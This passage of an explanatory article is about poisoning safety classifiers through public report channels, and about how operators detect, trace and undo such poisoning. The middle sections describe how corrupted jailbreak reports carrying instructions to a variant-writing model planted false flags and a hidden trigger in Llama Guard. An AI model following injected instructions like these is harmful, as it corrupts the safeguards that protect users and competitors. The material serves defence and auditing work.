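Ming and colleagues chose to keep the human approval, arguing that it makes the system "hard to poison". Their experiments don't test that claim, but they suggest that an automatic trigger can miss new threats. When they ran AdaptiveGuard on the same six threats, its detector never triggered an update for two kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary. Manipulative chats would probably cause the same problem.

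Sangfor's harmless examples may also offer some protection. When the threat is a new category of harmful content, these examples cover the same subject in similar language, so the classifier can't rely on the subject alone. The operator of the chat-excerpt form could extend this to names by pairing every manipulative variant that names a product with a harmless counterpart that also names it.

### What 18 corrupted reports did

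Huang and colleagues made a classifier flag harmless questions about one product by sending corrupted jailbreaks to a Rapid Response pipeline. They started with 900 jailbreaks, 300 from each of three techniques, and had a language model write 3,000 variants. They then retrained Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, on these and 3,000 harmless queries, 6,000 examples in all. Each reported jailbreak became three or four training examples, so 18 corrupted reports could supply about 60 corrupted examples, or 1% of the total. That share is an upper limit because the attack didn't work on every variant.

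The corrupted reports contained instructions aimed at the model that wrote the variants. When the attack worked, that model produced harmless questions, which entered training labelled as jailbreaks. The retrained classifier then flagged other harmless questions that shared the chosen feature:

| What the attacker targeted | Harmless questions flagged | Similar questions outside the target |
|---|---|---|
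| The name ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of those naming Claude |
| One subject (five tested) | 47% to 98%, average 77.8% | 4.7% on average |
| One format (five tested) | 91% to 100% | 0% to 23% |

The figures for ChatGPT and Claude come from the paper's text; one chart caption gives slightly lower figures. Among subjects, the attack worked best on professional law (98%) and worst on high-school biology (47%). An attack on econometrics also affected related subjects, such as machine learning. The formats included multiple-choice questions and JSON, a common data format. Without poisoning, the classifier flagged almost none of these questions.

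The attack was also less selective. At a 5% poisoning rate, the classifier flagged 39% to 50% of general harmless queries, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% after clean retraining.

Checking that each report contained a real jailbreak wouldn't have stopped the attack, because a language model rated 97% of the corrupted reports harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues also found that corrupted reports could make the classifier miss many real jailbreaks, even though the attacker could alter only examples labelled harmful.

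Reports had much less effect when they simply mentioned a product and gave no instructions to the variant-writing model. The classifier then flagged only 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions naming the product. This supports the earlier suspicion that a neural network learns less from a name when the rest of the example already explains the label. But ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are famous names, and the classifier might flag harmless questions about an obscure product more often.

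The results come mainly from one classifier and one family of models used to write variants, Google's Gemini. Eighteen reports would be a smaller share of a larger training set, and the experiment doesn't show how many an attacker would need to poison one. Still, the pipeline closely followed the published method, and before publishing, the researchers warned the companies they thought might be directly affected.

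### Two defences and their limits

The first defence Huang and colleagues tested was a language model that screened each report before it reached the variant-writing model. The screen missed 10.3% of the corrupted reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker who needs 18 corrupted reports to get through would have to send about 175. The roughly 157 rejected reports would be an obvious warning if somebody checked them.

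The researchers also tried removing the suspicious text and keeping the rest of each report. In 35% of the cases the screen caught, this removed everything, and in 56% it left traces of the attack. Rejecting a flagged report or sending it to staff is safer than cleaning it automatically.

For the second defence, the researchers replaced the variant-writing model with one that Meta had trained to ignore instructions embedded in the text it processes. False alarms on professional law, the only subject tested, fell from 98% to 0%. The defence does not protect against a company submitting truthful reports that it chose because they name a competitor's product.

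Huang and colleagues caution that their attacks used fixed, handwritten text. An attacker who adapts to the defence could do much better, and other researchers have already broken both this model and various screening systems. Huang and colleagues expect automated attacks to find a way past any variant-writing model. An operator should therefore use both defences and keep checking the variants.

The variants are a good place to check because the attack becomes visible there. If 60 of 3,000 supposed jailbreaks are harmless questions, a person who reads 100 at random has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. A second model could check all 3,000, but it would also reject some well-disguised real jailbreaks. The model that judged the reports failed to recognise 10% of the ordinary ones as harmful, so staff should read what it rejects.

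### What a human check costs

Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid-response system can't combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to poisoned data. Developers who want to adapt quickly are more likely to train on reports that nobody has read. A classifier that generalises well can cover new versions of an attack, but it can also extend a planted association to new inputs.

Despite this conflict, the published timings suggest that developers can make poisoning much harder with little delay. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours on an update that takes at least 16 hours. Anthropic needs up to three hours to build and evaluate a classifier and sometimes days to release it, so somebody could read a sample of variants in that time without delaying the release.

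Operators can also choose among several arrangements between full automation and full review.

Holding reports for a few days gives staff time to spot a batch of related submissions, but new jailbreaks keep working in the meantime. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could cause great damage. Rapid response suits misuse that requires many exchanges or does little harm each time. For the most dangerous requests, the operator needs a strong defence before the first jailbreak appears, because even an immediate update could come too late.

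**The operator can limit how many variants each report produces.** To place 60 examples in training, an attacker needs one false report if each can produce 1,000 variants, three if the limit is 20, and 20 if the limit is three. But a low limit also weakens the defence against real jailbreaks, as the rise from 1.3% to 12% without variants shows. A sensible compromise is to start with a low limit and raise it once staff have confirmed the report. The operator should also limit the total number of variants from related reports, in case one attacker sent them all.

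**Human approval of new categories.** Staff can approve each new kind of attack and let software handle further examples of it. This saves work, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack Huang and colleagues tested. Their 18 corrupted reports were among 300 examples of one known technique, so a single approval would have covered them all. The operator still has to check samples from approved categories, especially when the reports share a name, subject or format that the category doesn't require.

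A developer can block a new jailbreak with a text-matching rule that expires after staff have had time to examine the report. In Peng and colleagues' tests, rules written by a language model cut the success rate of the original jailbreak techniques by a factor of more than 15 after one example of each, but worked much less well on modified versions. The advantage of such rules is that a person can read them and see at a glance if one blocks every mention of a product, which isn't possible when a neural network has learned the same association.

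The rule should expire after a fixed time, such as three days, unless a person renews it. If new reports could renew it automatically, an attacker could keep a false rule in effect by sending more reports. Before the rule takes effect, software should test it on harmless text that includes many product names and reject it if it blocks too much of that text.

For a jailbreak classifier, a temporary rule can go live within minutes of a report, staff can confirm the report the same day, and the operator can then generate the full set of variants and retrain. If staff reject the report, the operator deletes the rule and the report never enters the training set.

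The chat-excerpt form doesn't need a fast route, because a manipulative habit lasts far longer than a phishing page. If the form receives 20 submissions a day and each takes three minutes to read, one person can review them all in an hour. Software can still suggest labels, write variants and train the classifier, but a person should approve every public excerpt before the software writes variants of it.

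## Test each new version, watch it in use and undo damage

Even if a person must approve each public excerpt, some of a rival's correctly labelled excerpts will get through. The operator can still catch the damage they cause by testing the retrained classifier before release, but the most common test, measuring the overall error rate, would almost certainly not reveal it.

### Why the overall error rate barely moves

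Suppose a product's name occurs in 0.1% of harmless conversations. Poisoning raises the false alarm rate on those conversations from 1% to 98%, the rate that Huang and colleagues reached for one product name. If nothing else changes, the overall false alarm rate becomes

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 98% = 1.097%

On a random test set of 10,000 harmless conversations, that means about 110 false alarms instead of 100. The count often varies by ten through chance alone, so the operator would have no reason to look further.

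Testing the classifier on 50 harmless conversations that all contain the name would reveal the problem at once. A clean version would probably flag none or one of them, and the poisoned version would flag about 49. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the operator investigates every name with at least three flags out of 50, it will catch a rise in the flag rate to 10% about nine times in ten. With 500 products, it will also investigate about seven unaffected names at each release, which will take staff a few minutes of reading.

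Errors like this also happen by accident. For two days in April 2025, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online marked legitimate emails from Adobe as spam. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, a machine learning model misclassified them because they resembled spam, especially if they contained links to Adobe's sites. The day after that error ended, users noticed the service quarantining mail from Gmail accounts. Microsoft blamed its models rather than an attacker, but a rival would benefit from either error.

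### Tests before release

The most direct test is name swapping, in which the operator inserts each product's name in turn into the same harmless conversations and compares the scores. Scores can reveal a problem before any verdict changes. For example, if most names score about 0.30 and one scores 0.55, a threshold of 0.60 blocks none of them, but a few more false submissions could push that one over. The operator should run the same test on manipulative conversations, because a name that lowers their scores may be helping a vendor avoid detection. Name swapping misses products the operator didn't list and attacks that target a subject or a format.

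The operator can compare the old and new versions on the same traffic without a list of names to check. Suppose it runs both on 100,000 recent conversations, and retraining changes 500 verdicts for ordinary reasons. If the poisoned name occurs in 100 conversations and the new version flags 97 more of them than the old one did, the name appears in 16% of all changed verdicts but only 0.1% of the traffic. Software can rank every word, subject and format by how much more common it is in the changed verdicts than in the traffic. However, the comparison can't reveal damage that the old version already had, and a patient attacker could spread the change over ten releases. To catch slow changes, the operator can also compare each release with a fixed reference version trained only on trusted examples.

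A private test set with no public submissions in it can reveal broad damage that two poisoned versions share. Attackers who can't see the set can't adjust their submissions to leave its results unchanged. Like the rest of the trusted set, it goes out of date. The operator also has to replace some of it regularly, because choosing between versions by their results on the same examples makes those results too optimistic.

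In a shadow trial, the new version scores live conversations, including those about products released last week, while the old version still makes the decisions. A name that occurs in 0.1% of conversations will appear 100 times a day on a service with 100,000 daily conversations, but only once a day on a service with 1,000. On the smaller service, 50 occurrences would take about seven weeks, so its operator should rely more on name swapping. A shadow trial also produces no complaints, because the new version blocks nothing, so the operator can let it make decisions for about 1% of users before releasing it to everyone.

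All of these tests can miss a hidden trigger, because the test text probably won't contain it and a careful attacker won't use it during the trial. The operator can look for triggers by inserting phrases that are unusually common in public submissions into manipulative test conversations and checking whether the scores fall. This would miss a trigger in the sentence structure, or one that never appears in the planted examples. Huang and colleagues created the second kind by removing references to Harry Potter from ordinary queries and getting the remaining text into training labelled as jailbreaks. The classifier came to treat Harry Potter as a sign of safety, and missed 87% of harmful requests that began with a sentence full of the characters' names, compared with 6% without poisoning.

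### Watch verdicts in use

After release, the operator should track the share of conversations that the classifier flags for each name, subject and format. The share is more useful than the count, which also rises when a product becomes popular. Even a few conversations can be enough to reveal a problem. If the normal rate is 1%, the chance that the classifier would flag the first three conversations about a small product is one in a million. Staff still have to read the conversations, because the flags may be correct, for example if an update has made the product manipulative. They should also investigate any sudden fall in the share.

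Misses are harder to notice because nothing visible happens. To find them, the operator can run the trusted-only reference version on a sample of live traffic and have staff read the chats that it flags but the live version passes. The reference version never trained on public submissions, so a backdoor planted through the public form shouldn't affect it. Staff may also find a trigger through the form if several people report manipulative chats that the classifier passed and all the chats contain the same odd phrase.

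Appeals reveal wrong blocks, but few people appeal. If 2% do, 50 wrong blocks will produce one appeal on average, so two or three appeals about one small product are enough reason to investigate.

An appeals channel is also a public input. A vendor can appeal against correct blocks, and a rival can send many complaints to make the operator withdraw a good version. The operator can check its own records to reject appeals about chats that never took place, but a recorded chat may still have been staged. Staff should therefore judge the text and ignore the number of appeals. If they uphold an appeal, they should lift the block without automatically adding the text to the training data.

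Deletion requests can be part of an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes attacks on image classifiers in which the planted examples have almost no effect until the attacker asks the operator to remove some of them. Suppose a form accepts examples of both classes, and a rival submits 20 manipulative and 20 harmless excerpts that name the small product from earlier. A filter that counts words gives the name a harmless-looking score of 0.45. If the rival then has the 20 harmless excerpts deleted, the score rises to 0.79. An operator should repeat its name tests after any deletion and consider removing everything else from the same source.

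When the classifier's verdict on a conversation changes and nobody knows why, staff should look at the submissions added since the last version that judged it correctly. Software can rank these by similarity to the conversation. If 20 of them name the same product, the operator can train a copy of the classifier without those 20 and see whether the old verdict returns.

### Return to the last good version

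Going back to an earlier version stops the harm while staff investigate. Microsoft did this with the Gmail error. BornCity's *Exchange Online* reports that users noticed the problem on 25 April and that Microsoft had restored the model's previous working version by 1 May. That was much slower than the eight hours Microsoft took to correct its antivirus detections in 2013.

The last good version may not be the previous one, so the operator should run the 50 test conversations through its stored versions, starting with the most recent, until one passes. It can do this only if it has kept the old versions and their thresholds.

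Restoring an older version also removes protection against newer attacks. If that would be dangerous, the operator can keep the new version and temporarily exempt content that mentions the affected product from automatic blocking. Staff would still need to read what the classifier flags, because otherwise anyone could avoid a block by mentioning the product.

The operator also has to reverse the decisions the bad version made. When Exchange Online produced false phishing alerts in 2026, engineers reviewed quarantined messages and restored the legitimate ones, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts*.

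### Trace the examples responsible

In a filter that counts words, staff can simply list the training examples that contain the affected word. A neural network doesn't keep such a record, so Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that works backwards from one wrong verdict:

1. Divide the training examples into two groups according to how each would change the network's internal numbers.
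2. Adjust a copy of the network so that it forgets one group.
3. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong verdict as before, treat that group as innocent and set it aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until no more innocent groups can be separated.

In one image test, making the network forget an unpoisoned group of examples raised its confidence in the wrong classification from roughly 91% to 98%, while making it forget the poisoned group lowered that confidence to about 0.1%. Across nine tests on images and malware, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified as poisoned were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. One test used a clean-label backdoor in a malware classifier, much like the one Severi and colleagues planted. The method traced it through 600,000 files in about 58 minutes. When the researchers used spectral signatures for the same task,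 only 2.1% of the files identified were poisoned.

Attackers who knew how the method worked could reduce its accuracy only slightly in most tests, and their attacks also became less effective. But the method needs the full training data and an example of the error, and it finds only the poisoned data that caused that error. Shan and colleagues didn't test it on text.

Shan and colleagues' method may not transfer well to language models because it groups examples using gradients, which measure how each example would change the model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of them poisoned. Tracing methods based on gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A new method that also used the model's internal representations found the poison with nearly 100% precision. An operator should first plant a few known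 poisoned examples in a test copy and check that its chosen method can find them.

Some tracing methods also need records made during training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which many parties jointly train a model on their own data, and traces an error to the parties responsible. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that such methods typically assume the operator stored gradients during training, so the operator has to choose a tracing method before training starts.

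Tracing finds the examples that caused an error, but these may include honest reports about the same product. The operator can use the result to repair the classifier but shouldn't accuse anyone of lying on that evidence alone.

### Remove the whole group, then retrain

Removing only the examples that staff have proved false may not stop the attack. In experiments reported in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm.

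*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the harm done by bad examples left in the data depends on what they have in common. Random labelling mistakes have little effect on how the classifier handles other examples. But if the bad examples share a trigger, the classifier can relearn the whole pattern from a few of them.

The word-score formula gives a similar result. If staff remove eight of the ten "harmless" examples that gave a new trigger word a score of 0.045, the word still scores 0.17, a strong sign of harmlessness. The small product's score recovers better because honest excerpts also mention the product. If staff remove 16 of the 20 false excerpts, the score falls from 0.79 to 0.45.

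The operator should remove everything likely to have come from the same source as the poisoned excerpts, using similar wording, shared names and provenance records such as arrival dates and credential batches to identify it. Staff can restore honest excerpts after checking them. The operator must also remove every variant of the deleted excerpts and discard any labels the poisoned version assigned, because either may reintroduce the error.

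Retraining should start from the original base model, not from the poisoned classifier. The new version then has to pass all the release tests, which should permanently include the conversations that exposed the attack.

### Shortcuts that try to make a model forget

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computing power, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that need less. These methods adjust a trained model to make it behave as if it had never seen certain examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them under generous conditions, giving each one a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. None consistently matched retraining.

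Some unlearning methods repaired broad damage fairly well. When 2.5% of an image classifier's training examples were poisoned, its accuracy fell to about 70%. Further training on the clean images raised accuracy to 87%, compared with 89% for full retraining. But the same method typically failed against targeted attacks. In a test on film reviews, no method fully removed a backdoor triggered by a particular word. The standard check for unlearning, which estimates whether a model was trained on a given example, made most methods look more successful than they were.

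The researchers suggest two reasons why the repairs fail. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so a short repair can't fully reverse the change. They also seem to move it in directions that training on clean examples hardly affects. These explanations are less certain than the failures themselves because the supporting experiments used simple models. *MUBox* (2025) likewise found that results varied greatly with the type of attack.

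Later work offers partial answers. Schoepf and colleagues add spare neurons to a network, steer the corrupted information into them and then switch them off. This worked well even when the operator had identified only a small part of the bad data, but they tested it only on image classifiers. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for when the training data no longer exists. The operator trains the model briefly on similar bad examples, measures how the model changes and applies the opposite change.

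Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) give the most relevant reply for a text classifier in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. They point out that older methods can shift a trigger's effect instead of removing it. In a safety classifier with two labels, a trigger that once hid harmful content might then cause harmless content to be flagged. Their method trains the model to treat two texts the same way when they are identical except for the trigger.

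The method's results came closest to those of retraining in 30 of 45 test settings, which included hate speech. With one model and a trigger phrase, accuracy on hate-speech data containing the trigger was within 0.7 percentage points of a retrained model's. With another model and a trigger based on sentence structure, accuracy on news articles was almost 32 points lower than after retraining. The method also has to estimate the trigger first, and it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

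For most safety classifiers, retraining is better than unlearning. Anthropic built a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes, so unlearning would save little time. It might serve as a temporary repair when the operator can't return to an older version.

### What to publish

Publishing the training data would let outsiders find errors that staff missed. A small company could search for its name, and researchers could look for groups of suspicious excerpts. X's public data and code helped researchers find the weaknesses in Community Notes. But attackers could use the same data to see which of their submissions the operator accepted, which wording passed the screen, and which products had few harmless examples to protect them. Chat excerpts also contain private details that staff may fail to remove.

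It is safer to publish statistics on how many submissions arrived, how many entered training, and how often the classifier flags harmless test conversations about each product, along with what went wrong in past incidents. The operator should wait a few months before publishing results for individual products, since a rival could otherwise use them to check whether an attack had worked. The operator can give the full data to a few outside auditors under a confidentiality agreement. It can also publish one hash of each complete training set, so that auditors can confirm they received the version it used.

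### A checklist for auditors

An auditor will learn more from asking the operator to demonstrate these things than from reading its policies.

| Stage | Ask the operator to | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Trace a random training example back to its arrival | No date, channel or original text |
| Screening | Submit 20 false excerpts about an invented product to a test copy | Nobody has tried this |
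| Labelling | Show gold questions about small and new products | Submitters' claims become labels |
| Variants | Name the person who approved a recent report | One unread report can produce hundreds of examples |
| Training | Count the public and trusted examples that mention one small product | Staff know only the overall public share |
| Release | Show that product's false alarm rate in the old and new versions | Staff measure only overall accuracy |
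| Monitoring | Explain the last alert and the last upheld appeal | Appeals go straight into training |
| Recovery | Restore an old version, then retrain without one week's submissions | Nobody knows how long this takes |
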